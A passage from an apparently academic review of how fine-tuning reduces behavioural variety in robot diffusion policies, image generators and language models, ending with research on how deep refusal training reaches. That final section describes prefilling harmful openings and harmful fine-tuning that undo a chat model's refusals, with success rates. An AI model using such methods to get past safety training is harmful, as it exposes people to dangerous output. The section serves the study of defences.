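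Simsir and Oguz (2026) also found in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* that steering left a single dominant path on Avoid. They judged this from plotted paths and did not publish a count of routes. Their remedy adds a learned shift to random noise, $w=\varepsilon+\Delta(s,\varepsilon)$, and limits the average squared size of the shift to $\delta$. The robot kept a broad set of routes with $\delta=0.01$ but concentrated on a narrow set with $\delta=0.3$.

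Such a limit does not guarantee that a mode survives. Simsir and Oguz most often use $\delta=0.35$. In the threshold example, this allows a uniform shift of 0.59, which would lower the right-hand route's share from 40% to 20%. But the network also receives the noise as input, so it could shift only the inputs above the threshold, each just far enough to cross it. This would eliminate the route with an average squared shift of 0.33, which is within the limit.

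On a task for a simulated robot hand, Simsir and Oguz report that DPPO kept the entropy of individual actions near its original level, while steering lowered it. This is consistent with the loss of routes in Avoid, since actions can vary widely along a single route. On the hand task, they steered a flow-based policy but applied DPPO to a diffusion policy, so the difference in entropy may partly reflect the architecture. When they steered both kinds of policy under matched conditions on a hopping task, final performance was similar, but they measured only the return.

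### A bonus for distinguishable behavior

Longhini and colleagues counter the collapse with a bonus based on mutual information. At the start of each run, the program draws a code $z$, say one of four, and gives it to the steering network for the whole run. A classifier $q$ tries to guess the code from the states that the robot visits. The total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big],$$

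where $\lambda$ now sets the weight of the bonus. With four equally likely codes, the term in brackets is $\log 4$, about 1.39, when the classifier is certain and right, and 0 when it can do no better than chance. The steering network first trains on the bonus alone, so that different codes come to produce different behavior before the task reward can favor one of them.

The measure was checked on frozen policies trained on one, two and four goals. The estimated mutual information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06, against theoretical maxima of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. All runs started from the same point, so a code could lead to a particular goal only through the noise. The results are therefore direct evidence that the policies trained on two and four goals had more than one mode.

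With the bonus, fine-tuned policies solved between 7.3 and 10 of the 24 routes in Avoid. Their entropy came close to the original 0.63, but they still missed at least half of the 20 original routes. In Lift, the bonus restored the second side under the corrective policy and mostly under steering, but not under two-step weight changes, which still solved one side, with an entropy of 0.06. For ANYmal, the bonus raised the number of goals solved with steering from 1 to 3.7, whereas two general-purpose exploration bonuses left it at 1. In Kitchen, steering with the bonus solved 2.3 orders on average, and success fell from 99% to 82%.

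The bonus rewards any difference that the classifier can detect, even one within a single mode. Two codes sometimes led to the same goal by slightly different paths. When the four goals were rotated by 45 degrees, the corrective policy solved only three of them with four codes and needed eight codes to solve all four. The bonus also doesn't distinguish wanted modes from unwanted ones. If people wanted the robot to stop passing on the right, a bonus for keeping both sides distinguishable would work against that change.

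### What remains when the steering network is gone

After steering in Avoid, the policy nearly always took one route, but its weights were unchanged from when it had completed 20. If someone disconnects the steering network and draws ordinary random noise again, the robot goes back to taking the original routes at their original frequencies. Longhini and colleagues mention this consequence but did not test it for steering alone. Simsir and Oguz state it precisely for their own method, in which a learned shift of zero restores the original distribution. This recovery follows from the design, provided that the sampler and the observations are unchanged.

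Steering therefore seems a fragile way to suppress a behavior, though this is an inference rather than an experimental finding. In the threshold example, removing the shift immediately returns the right-hand route from 1.2% to 40%. *LoRN* describes an extreme case, in which a search finds one fixed noise vector that improves a policy in all states. With that vector and a deterministic sampler, the policy has only one action per observation, but its weights can still produce everything they could before.

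A corrective policy can be switched off in the same way, but changed weights can't, although anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can reload them. Longhini and colleagues tested a related case in Lift. They trained a steering network together with either a corrective policy or weight changes, then returned to random noise. The corrective policy still solved both sides, with an entropy of 0.93. The policy with changed weights still solved only one side, and its entropy went from 0.06 to 0.08, so random noise did not bring the lost side back. This is only one task, but the result is consistent with the suppression now being in the weights.

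Their robustness tests do not show whether lost modes return under new conditions. They added noise to ANYmal's observations or immobilized a leg joint, and in both cases steering without the bonus reached only one goal. But that steering network had trained under the same disturbance. Testing whether lost modes return would require training it on the intact robot and then disabling the joint.

### Fine-tuning on preferences

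In the experiments described so far, the task reward determined which modes survived. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a reward network on a person's comparisons of 1,024 pairs of states from a diffusion policy's own runs. It then fine-tuned the policy by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty summed over the denoising steps.

In Push-T, the person preferred the arm to stay out of one corner of the workspace. Fine-tuning raised the share of runs that avoided the corner from 0% to 100%. (The paper describes these figures as the share of runs that entered the corner, which would contradict its conclusion.) Success fell from 98% to 90%, and the average run grew from 58 to 120 steps, because the arm had to take a longer route. In a block-stacking task, people's preferences for closer and straighter stacks agreed with the task, and success rose from 88% to 92% and 96%,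 respectively.

In Push-T, a large KL penalty weight left the behavior almost unchanged, while a small one damaged performance because the learned reward covered the preference and not the original task. The reward network's output also stayed near zero at positions the pretrained policy had not visited, so training gave the policy little guidance there. Chen and colleagues evaluated *FDPP* in the environments used for training and did not count routes. The arm avoided the corner completely in those environments, but the results do not show whether it would return to the corner from an unusual starting position.

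**Moving a policy toward a mode it seldom used.** *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) offers the closest comparison to the robot at the obstacle, since it made "pass on the left" the preferred mode in Avoid. It applies DPO to diffusion policies by adding up the exact shifts in log-probability over all denoising steps for each recorded action, instead of using the denoising-error substitute. It splits a preference between two whole runs into a separate comparison at every time step, assuming that each action in the preferred run is better than its counterpart in the other. That assumption is crude, because the two robots are usually in different places at the same time step.

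Ordinary DPO tries to satisfy every comparison, so wrong labels pull the policy the wrong way. Vatsa and colleagues convert each of the $n$ comparisons into a soft vote $\hat V_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimize

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V_i-(1-\gamma)\,n\Big),$$

up to a scaling factor close to one. With 100 comparisons and $\gamma=0.3$, the loss becomes small once the votes pass 70, so the policy can ignore up to 30 comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred mode occurred.

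| Task | Before fine-tuning | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Avoid | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Stacking | 26% | 52% | 41% |
| Aligning | 82% | 90% | 86% |

A program generated the labels from the known modes and then flipped some at random. Random flips are simpler than the errors people make. In Avoid and Pushing, Vatsa and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ to match the known share of flipped labels. With correct labels, ordinary DPO did about as well.

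The tasks differ greatly in how much of the unpreferred behavior remains. In Sorting, 62% of runs still did not follow the preferred order after training on correct labels, so the other orders were hardly suppressed. In Avoid, the success rate equals the share of left-hand runs at every noise level, most likely because only successful runs counted as left-hand and no run succeeded on the right. With correct labels, 12% of Avoid runs failed, and the published rates don't show which side they attempted.

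A low rate for the unwanted mode can mean that the robot fails in some other way, as happened with SimPO, a competing method. When 20% of the labels were flipped, SimPO produced the preferred route in 9% of runs and succeeded in 10%. The policy mostly failed rather than returning to the right-hand route, which it had previously completed in more than half of its runs. This resembles the preference displacement that Lambert describes, in which probability moves to behaviors outside the preference pairs. Vatsa and colleagues measured alignment and success in the training environments, but did not test whether the unpreferred modes return under changed conditions.

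**Moving beyond the initial range.** Both of these methods shift a policy among behaviors that it already shows or can easily reach. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, try to produce behavior that almost never occurs at first. In each round the robot makes a batch of runs, and a person or a scoring rule selects the best ones. The policy then learns two distributions, one from the selected runs, $p^+$, and one from all successful runs so far, $p$. To generate the next batch, it exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $w$, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

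$$p_w(\tau)\propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p^+(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole run. With $w=1$, the result is the selected distribution. Rho and colleagues used $w=5$ for PI0.5, a large flow-based vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy that takes instructions in words.

One preference was for a real robot arm to take a higher path when carrying a cube to a plate. Three rounds of 50 runs raised the path's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimeters. Other preferences cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds and made the robot throw the cube 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, the most aggressive steering reduced task success by 20 to 30%.

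The formula suggests that initial variety matters because, in theory, guidance only reweights what the policy already does. If heights are normally distributed and a person selects the highest 40% of runs, the selected runs average about one standard deviation above the mean. A policy's mean height would then rise by roughly 1 centimeter per round if the standard deviation is 1 centimeter, and by roughly 0.1 centimeters if it is 0.1 centimeters. Real networks can go further, because the program exaggerates the difference between two predictions at every sampling step and can produce movements that neither distribution contained.

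Rho and colleagues tested this dependence with two versions of PI0.5, each trained on 100 demonstrations centered on a height of 15 centimeters. The version trained on heights from 12.5 to 17.5 centimeters reached about 24 centimeters with over 85% success. The version trained on heights from 14 to 16 centimeters reached about 20 centimeters with roughly 50% success. So two policies with the same architecture can respond quite differently to the same preference because of small differences in their demonstrations.

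Another comparison used simulated tasks, diffusion policies and the same number of preference labels for each method. Steering the noise had little effect when the desired behavior was outside the policy's initial range, as one would expect if the frozen weights limit the available behaviors. On one task, *FDPP* produced a larger detour than *PrefPI* and succeeded more often, but it failed to speed up another task. *PrefPI* covers both diffusion and flow-based policies but tests them on different tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of architecture.

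Plotted paths from before and after fine-tuning hardly overlapped in the simulated detour tasks, but Rho and colleagues did not test whether the old paths return in new scenes. The design gives some reason to expect that they could, because PI0.5 learns the preferred distribution under an instruction with an extra marker in front and a broader distribution under the plain instruction. It learns the broader distribution from all successful runs since the first round, including the low paths that people did not prefer. Without the marker and the guidance, the policy would probably take some of those paths again.

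### Modes that random sampling misses

In one scene from *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot told to pick up some butter picked up another object with all 32 noise inputs tried. With a steering method called CDS, it picked up the butter in 26 of 32 attempts. The 32 failures alone could not rule out a success rate of up to 9% without steering. The weights can evidently support the behavior, but the steered successes don't show that random noise would ever have produced it.

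Searching the noise can also fail to find a mode that the demonstrations contained. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Control*, trained diffusion policies on tasks with several modes and then changed each scene so that only one trained mode remained possible. They used one demonstration of that mode to search for noise that would make the frozen policy reproduce it. In the two changed scenes for each task, this worked in 88 to 100% of trials for closing a drawer, in at most 7.5% for picking up a cup, and never for placing a block or taking meat off a grill. In the original scenes, the policies had succeeded in 60% of runs with the block and 52.5% with the meat.

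When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with an explicit behavior code as an extra input, it succeeded in 84 to 100% of the same trials. They attribute the standard policy's failures to the search, because a small change in the noise can change the path greatly and unpredictably. The standard policy may also have learned some modes poorly or not at all, and a failed search is consistent with either explanation.

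## Experiments on variety in image and language models after preference training

Large image and language models lose variety when developers train them toward a reward, much as the simulated robots lost routes. Their modes are harder to count than the robots' routes. A program can check which side of an obstacle a robot passed, but nobody has a complete list of the distinct pictures that could illustrate a prompt such as "a cozy living room". Researchers instead measure how much a model's outputs differ from one another, but a measure that works for one architecture can fail for another.

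### Constant entropy in flow-based image models

Flow-GRPO applies the GRPO algorithm to flow-based image models, adding fresh noise during sampling as Flow-SDE does for robots. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to fine-tune FLUX, a flow-based text-to-image model. The reward was PickScore, a network that predicts which of two images people would prefer. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The average distance between images, computed from the features of an image network called DINO, fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of distinct images, fell from 5.14 to 2.82. Yet the policy's entropy, the usual measure of randomness in reinforcement learning, stayed constant throughout training.

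The reason lies in how the sampler adds noise. One step from a noisier state $x_t$ to a cleaner one is

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)+\sigma_t\sqrt{dt}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning changes $\mu_\theta$, the center of the step's distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width, which the noise schedule fixes in advance:

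$$H_t=\frac d2\big(1+\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2\,dt)\big),$$

with $d$ the number of values in $x_t$. No change to the network's weights can alter this number. The starting noise always comes from the same distribution too, so the entropy of the whole sampling path is also constant.

A small robot example shows where the lost variety goes. Suppose the policy draws a starting noise $z$ and then takes one random step to a route $x$. Negative $z$ leads to routes close to −1 and positive $z$ to routes close to +1. Fine-tuning then sends every $z$ to −1. The path's entropy can be split in two ways:

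$$H(z)+H(x\mid z)=H(x)+H(z\mid x).$$

Both terms on the left are the same before and after. On the right, the entropy of the routes, $H(x)$, has fallen by $\log 2$, and the other term has risen by $\log 2$ because we can no longer tell from the finished route whether $z$ was negative. The measured entropy is the sum of these two terms, so it stays the same even though the routes have become less varied.

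An autoregressive model's output is the sequence of tokens it samples, so the output's entropy is the sum of the entropies of the successive token choices. Training changes the token probabilities and can therefore change these entropies.

Tan and colleagues propose perceptual entropy, which measures how much a step's noise changes what the image shows. They decode the noisy result $x_{t-1}$ and the center $m$ of its distribution into images and pass both through a network that extracts visual features. If $\phi$ stands for the decoding and the feature extraction together, perceptual entropy is

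$$H_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{t-1})-\phi(m)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,dt}\right]+\text{constant}.$$

Without $\phi$, the average would always be $d/2$. Because $\phi$ leaves out some details, the average can fall if noise that used to change a face or a background now changes only those details.

Perceptual entropy is not a count of modes either. It covers only the variation that fresh noise adds around one center, and a choice that the starting noise has already settled doesn't count. In the robot example, with the features equal to the positions, it would be the same before and after the right-hand route disappeared. As a training signal, though, it worked much better than ordinary entropy:

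| Training of FLUX | PickScore | DINO distance | Vendi score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With a KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| With a bonus for ordinary entropy | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With a bonus for perceptual entropy | 0.239 | 0.69 | 4.52 |

The bonus for ordinary entropy preserved no variety, as expected, because that entropy can't change. A stronger version of the perceptual bonus raised the Vendi score to 6.41, above the original FLUX model's score, so the variety it produces may not consist of the original model's modes.

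Tan and colleagues show that each policy-gradient update reduces the reverse KL divergence, and they attribute the collapse to this. Their explanation is doubtful because, for small updates, a forward KL divergence to the same target would push in nearly the same direction. Repetition seems a more likely cause. Each round moves probability toward images that scored above their group's average, and GRPO divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. If half the images in a group score 0.240 and half score 0.241, their advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A very slight bias in the reward network can therefore eliminate a mode over many rounds.

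### Early denoising steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the same competition with an equation. If mode $k$ has probability $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, then

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

A mode grows when its reward is above the current average, which raises the average and makes the other modes shrink faster. Only the mode with the highest reward survives, unless several tie exactly.

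They also tested when images diverge during generation by having groups of images share more and more of their denoising steps before splitting. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety, which fits the theory that a policy commits to a mode partway through denoising.

The usual KL penalty is weakest in just these steps. For one step it equals

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t},$$

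and in Flow-GRPO $\sigma_t^2$ is proportional to $t/(1-t)$, with $t=1$ for pure noise. The same shift of the center therefore costs 81 times less at $t=0.9$ than at $t=0.1$. This imbalance comes from the noise schedule, and an autoregressive model has no counterpart to it.

*DiverseGRPO* drops the division by $\sigma_t^2$, applies the KL penalty only in the first four steps, and adds a bonus for images that belong to small clusters. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-based model, the average visual distance between images was 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO at almost the same PickScore. But this Flow-GRPO run had no KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that penalizing only the early steps works better than penalizing all of them.

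### A diffusion model and a flow model with the same rewards

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and a flow-based model (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium) with the same algorithm and the same rewards. A Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability on a single output, the extreme case of mode collapse. The table gives the results when the reward was PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

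| Training | Diffusion: Vendi score | Diffusion: reward | Flow: Vendi score | Flow: reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.0 | 0.27 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 36.9 | 0.59 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.7 | 0.55 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| DRIFT | 44.9 | 0.92 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

GRPO cut the Vendi score by 53% in the diffusion model and 50% in the flow-based one. With HPSv2, another network that predicts human preferences, the reductions were 48% and 54%. Neither architecture consistently lost more variety by this measure.

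The two models do differ in generalized recall, which estimates how much of the original model's range of images the fine-tuned model still covers. With PickScore, it fell from 1 to 0.20 in the diffusion model and to 0.07 in the flow-based one, and HPSv2 gave a similar gap. Recall also falls when all the images move to a new style, even if they still differ widely from one another. The flow-based model gained more reward under GRPO, so it may simply have moved further from its starting point. The two models also differ in network, size and training data, any of which could produce the gap.

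Liu and colleagues' remedy, DRIFT, leaves out images with unusual rewards, adds noise to the prompts during training, and rewards differences within a group of images. In the diffusion model, it barely raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety, above that of an ordinary KL penalty, so by that measure its main benefit was a much higher reward. Its advantage looks larger on DreamSim, a measure of visual difference, but DreamSim was also part of its training reward.

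Liu and colleagues' bonus for variety can change which policy is best, although they state a theorem that it doesn't. The theorem doesn't apply to the bonus as they use it because, added up over a whole denoising run, the bonus equals the final image's difference from the rest of its group. That difference varies from image to image, so the bonus can change which images get the highest reward. If the theorem did apply, the bonus couldn't prevent collapse in an ideally trained policy without a KL penalty.

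### Variety across prompts

A model can also lose variety by giving similar answers to requests that ask for different things. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term preference mode collapse for a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images. They wrote 3,200 prompts that name particular faces, art styles, layouts or tones, and measured each kind of variety separately:

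- For faces, they average the similarity between all pairs of generated faces, as judged by a face-recognition network.
- For styles, they estimate how much of a collection of real paintings turns up as the closest match to some generated image, compared with the same figure for other real paintings.
- For layouts, they subtract from one the average overlap between objects in images from the same prompt.
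- For tones, they add up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

They fine-tuned FLUX with HPS-v2.1, a version of the preference network above. In a second run they added a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text.

| Measure | FLUX | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with CLIP score | D²-Align |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Similarity between faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
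| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

With the preference network alone, Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage. When twenty human evaluators chose the model that best showed the requested variety of tones, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX 26.7% of the time.

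Only the layout measure compares images from the same prompt. A model with a single mode per prompt could score well on the other three by producing whichever style each prompt names, such as Cubism or Rococo. Much of the lost variety is therefore a failure to follow instructions. On a separate test of whether images contain the requested objects, Flow-GRPO fell from 0.663 to 0.517, and adding the CLIP score to the reward brought it back to 0.636. The same model, trained with the same algorithm, collapsed far less once the reward depended more on the prompt.

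Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to biases in the reward network. For example, it overrates glossy images, and adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers their scores. Their method, D²-Align, learns a correction vector $b$ in the space where the reward network represents text. Apart from some rescaling, it replaces the prompt's representation $e$ with $e+2b$. The vector $b$ maximizes the score of images from the original, frozen model. The corrected reward therefore favors images like those the model made before fine-tuning, which may work somewhat like a KL penalty.

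The comparison is hard to interpret because D²-Align trained the image model for 20 steps and Flow-GRPO for 300. SRPO, another method in the study, also used 20 steps and kept style and layout variety at or above the original level. The steps of these algorithms aren't equivalent, but some of D²-Align's advantage may come from stopping early.

### Modes learned from samples and from rewards

Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026), in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, compared training on examples with training on a reward in a two-dimensional test. They pretrained a flow-based model to produce points in one cluster and then fine-tuned it toward a target with two clusters. Two of the methods learned from samples of the target: standard fine-tuning, and the gradual version that they propose. The gradual version minimizes

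$$\|v_\theta-v_q\|^2+\beta\,\|v_\theta-v_{\theta_0}\|^2,$$

where $v_q$ is the target's velocity field and $v_{\theta_0}$ the pretrained one. For a given $\beta$, the best field is the weighted average $(v_q+\beta v_{\theta_0})/(1+\beta)$. Training lowers $\beta$ toward zero, so the model moves smoothly from the old behavior to the new. The table shows how many of the generated points landed within a fixed distance of each cluster's center.

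| Method | Learns from | Upper cluster | Lower cluster |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard fine-tuning | Samples | 45% | 39% |
| Gradual fine-tuning | Samples | 36% | 47% |
| Adjoint Matching | Reward | 39% | 23% |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | Reward | 4% | 0% |

Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee describe the results of the reward-based methods as mode collapse, but the pretrained model had only one mode, so these methods failed to fill two new modes evenly rather than losing existing ones. The first two methods also had an advantage because the samples showed where both clusters were and how common each should be. Within a single architecture, the form of the feedback can therefore determine how many modes a policy ends up with.

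### Language models that settle on one format

The best evidence from autoregressive models comes from an experiment with easily recognized modes. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) pretrained language models from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three sets of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, each set in its own style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary English. A program can identify which set an answer imitates from its layout. *Echo Chamber* then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

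In a 150-million-parameter model with all three formats, nearly every answer took the TinyGSM form before training had completed one pass through the problems. Accuracy rose most during the same period. By the end of training, however, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

Models usually converged on their most accurate format, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and it converged on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the new model began with a similar mix but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. It ended with lower accuracy than the first model. Model size also affected which format a model converged on. A one-billion-parameter model, pretrained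 on the same three datasets as the small one, converged on English solutions, although these were its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate.

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ would not collapse so completely, because all correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose that on some problem, one format accounts for 62% of the answers and is right 10% of the time, while another accounts for 28% and is right 30% of the time. The correct answers then divide 42 to 58 between the two formats, and an ideal policy with a small $\beta$ would keep that split. The real models gave nearly 100% of their answers in one format, so the loss of variety must come from the training process, as in the theorem of Dang and colleagues. With a KL weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the small three-format model kept some English answers and had about the same accuracy.

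In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DPO, which trains on preference pairs rather than rewards for correct answers. They asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model already chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The DPO pairs ranked a correctly formatted answer above a badly formatted one, so the labels didn't favor any name. DPO still reduced the variety of the answers, and reduced it more when the model generated new pairs during training.

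Lanchantin and colleagues reversed the effect by changing the pairs. They kept the DPO loss but marked rare valid answers as preferred and common valid answers as rejected. Variety improved by up to 30% over the original model and by up to 45.6% over DPO with new pairs. The choice of pairs can thus greatly affect variety even when the architecture and the loss stay the same.

### Problems that a model no longer solves

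Reinforcement learning often improves a language model's first answer but worsens the best of its answers over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 30% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, it solves nearly all of them. If training makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, its score with one attempt doubles to 60%, but its score with 16 attempts falls to 60%.

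Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found this pattern when they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries. They compared training with no KL penalty, the usual reverse KL penalty, and a forward KL penalty. The Bird benchmark matches the training data, and Spider is a related benchmark. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

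| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| No KL penalty (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, the direction of the KL penalty made almost no difference. On Spider and on mathematics, which the training didn't cover, models trained with the forward penalty kept much more of their original ability. Li and colleagues also found that models trained with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty still solved about 85% of the problems that the original model had solved in eight attempts.

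That figure somewhat overstates the loss. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so even an unchanged model would fail on some previously solved problems when retested.

The forward method also differs from the reverse one in using a store of correct answers. Before training, Li and colleagues collected questions that the original model answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, about a quarter of the total, and stored correct answers to them. The forward penalty trains the model to keep giving those answers, and the remaining questions have no penalty. Replaying these answers might explain the results whatever the direction of the divergence, much as the origin of the training samples explained forgetting in the work that Lambert describes. Even a small store helped, as a variant with a related divergence solved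 87.2% of Spider problems within 16 attempts after training that replayed answers to only 692 of the 8,958 questions.

### Comparing losses across architectures

Autoregressive, diffusion and flow-based models all lost variety in these experiments, but the causes may differ. A preference network gives almost every image a slightly different score, so even the ideal policy would concentrate on a few images when $\beta$ is small. In the mathematics and persona experiments, the models collapsed even though all acceptable answers counted as equally good. Training an autoregressive model on a preference network's scores and a diffusion model on pass-or-fail rewards would help separate the effects of reward and architecture.

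The measures of variety also aren't directly comparable between image and language models. Entropy over sampling steps can't reveal a collapse in a diffusion or flow-based model with a fixed noise schedule, so researchers have to compare finished images. Token entropy can fall in an autoregressive model, but it may still be a poor measure of lost modes. Three equally common answer formats contribute at most $\log 3$, about 1.1 nats, to the entropy of a response. A 200-token response with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has a total of 60, so losing two formats would hardly change the total, though it would be much clearer at the few tokens that determine the format.

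Scores with the same name can be incompatible. Tan and colleagues report a Vendi score of 6.8 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while Liu and colleagues report 72.7, because the score depends on which images and features are used to compute it. A halved Vendi score in an image model also can't be compared with a seven-point drop on Bird in a language model to determine which architecture lost more variety.

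None of these losses shows that a behavior is gone from the weights. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments, a rare side view of an elephant turned up at training step 720, and the bonus for small clusters kept such views in the model's output from then on. The language model that Li and colleagues trained without a penalty solved 67.7% of Bird problems in 16 attempts but about 75% in 256, so some of the missing solutions had only become rare. Later experiments test more directly whether image content that developers removed on purpose can return.

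## Experiments that trace refusal through the generation process

Refusal training teaches a language model to apologize and decline when it would otherwise have answered a harmful request. Researchers can recognize both compliance and refusal in a partly written response, so they can trace where in the generation process the training changed the model's behavior. In an autoregressive model they do this token by token, and in a masked diffusion model they also follow the denoising steps.

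### The opening of an autoregressive response

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which had not yet learned to refuse. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully on its own, but only 16.4% when its response was started for it with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it was started with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could succeed by changing only the opening words.

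To find out whether it works this way, they took a fixed harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$ and computed, at every position $k$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. In the extreme case, a model would never start a harmful answer but would finish one that was already under way. The chat model came partway to this extreme. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer in place, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%, although it almost never did so without them.

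Qi and colleagues trace this shallow alignment to what the model sees in training. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the reward can't teach it what to do after one. (The small gradients on late tokens that Lyu and colleagues derive would add to the effect.)

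If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after $k$ tokens and a refusal follows, and they trained the chat model to produce the refusal $r$ by minimizing

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

Here $h_{\le k}$ is the beginning of the harmful answer, with $k$ set to zero half the time and to between 1 and 100 otherwise. Qi and colleagues mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behavior. Training reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when the answer began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. Scores on most capability tests hardly changed. Divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, but they point out that divergence doesn't show whether a change is for the better, so the judged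 answers are the more important result.

They also tested the role of the opening by fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful answers. After six gradient steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the chat model's distribution and left the later ones almost free. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A model trained with the penalty still learned a harmless database task almost perfectly. Protecting the first five tokens therefore preserved most refusals, but the protected model may have become more likely to continue a harmful answer that it would not begin, because its later tokens could change almost freely.

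Preference training can also suppress unsafe tokens deeper into a response without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Across three models, the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Changing the training procedure alone can therefore nearly triple suppression at these later positions.

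When an autoregressive model shows only weak resistance late in a harmful response, its internal state may still indicate that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of responses. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless text using the network's internal state at these markers, and the separation became clearer as the response grew longer. The state at the last generated word was much less informative.

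### Denoising steps and response positions

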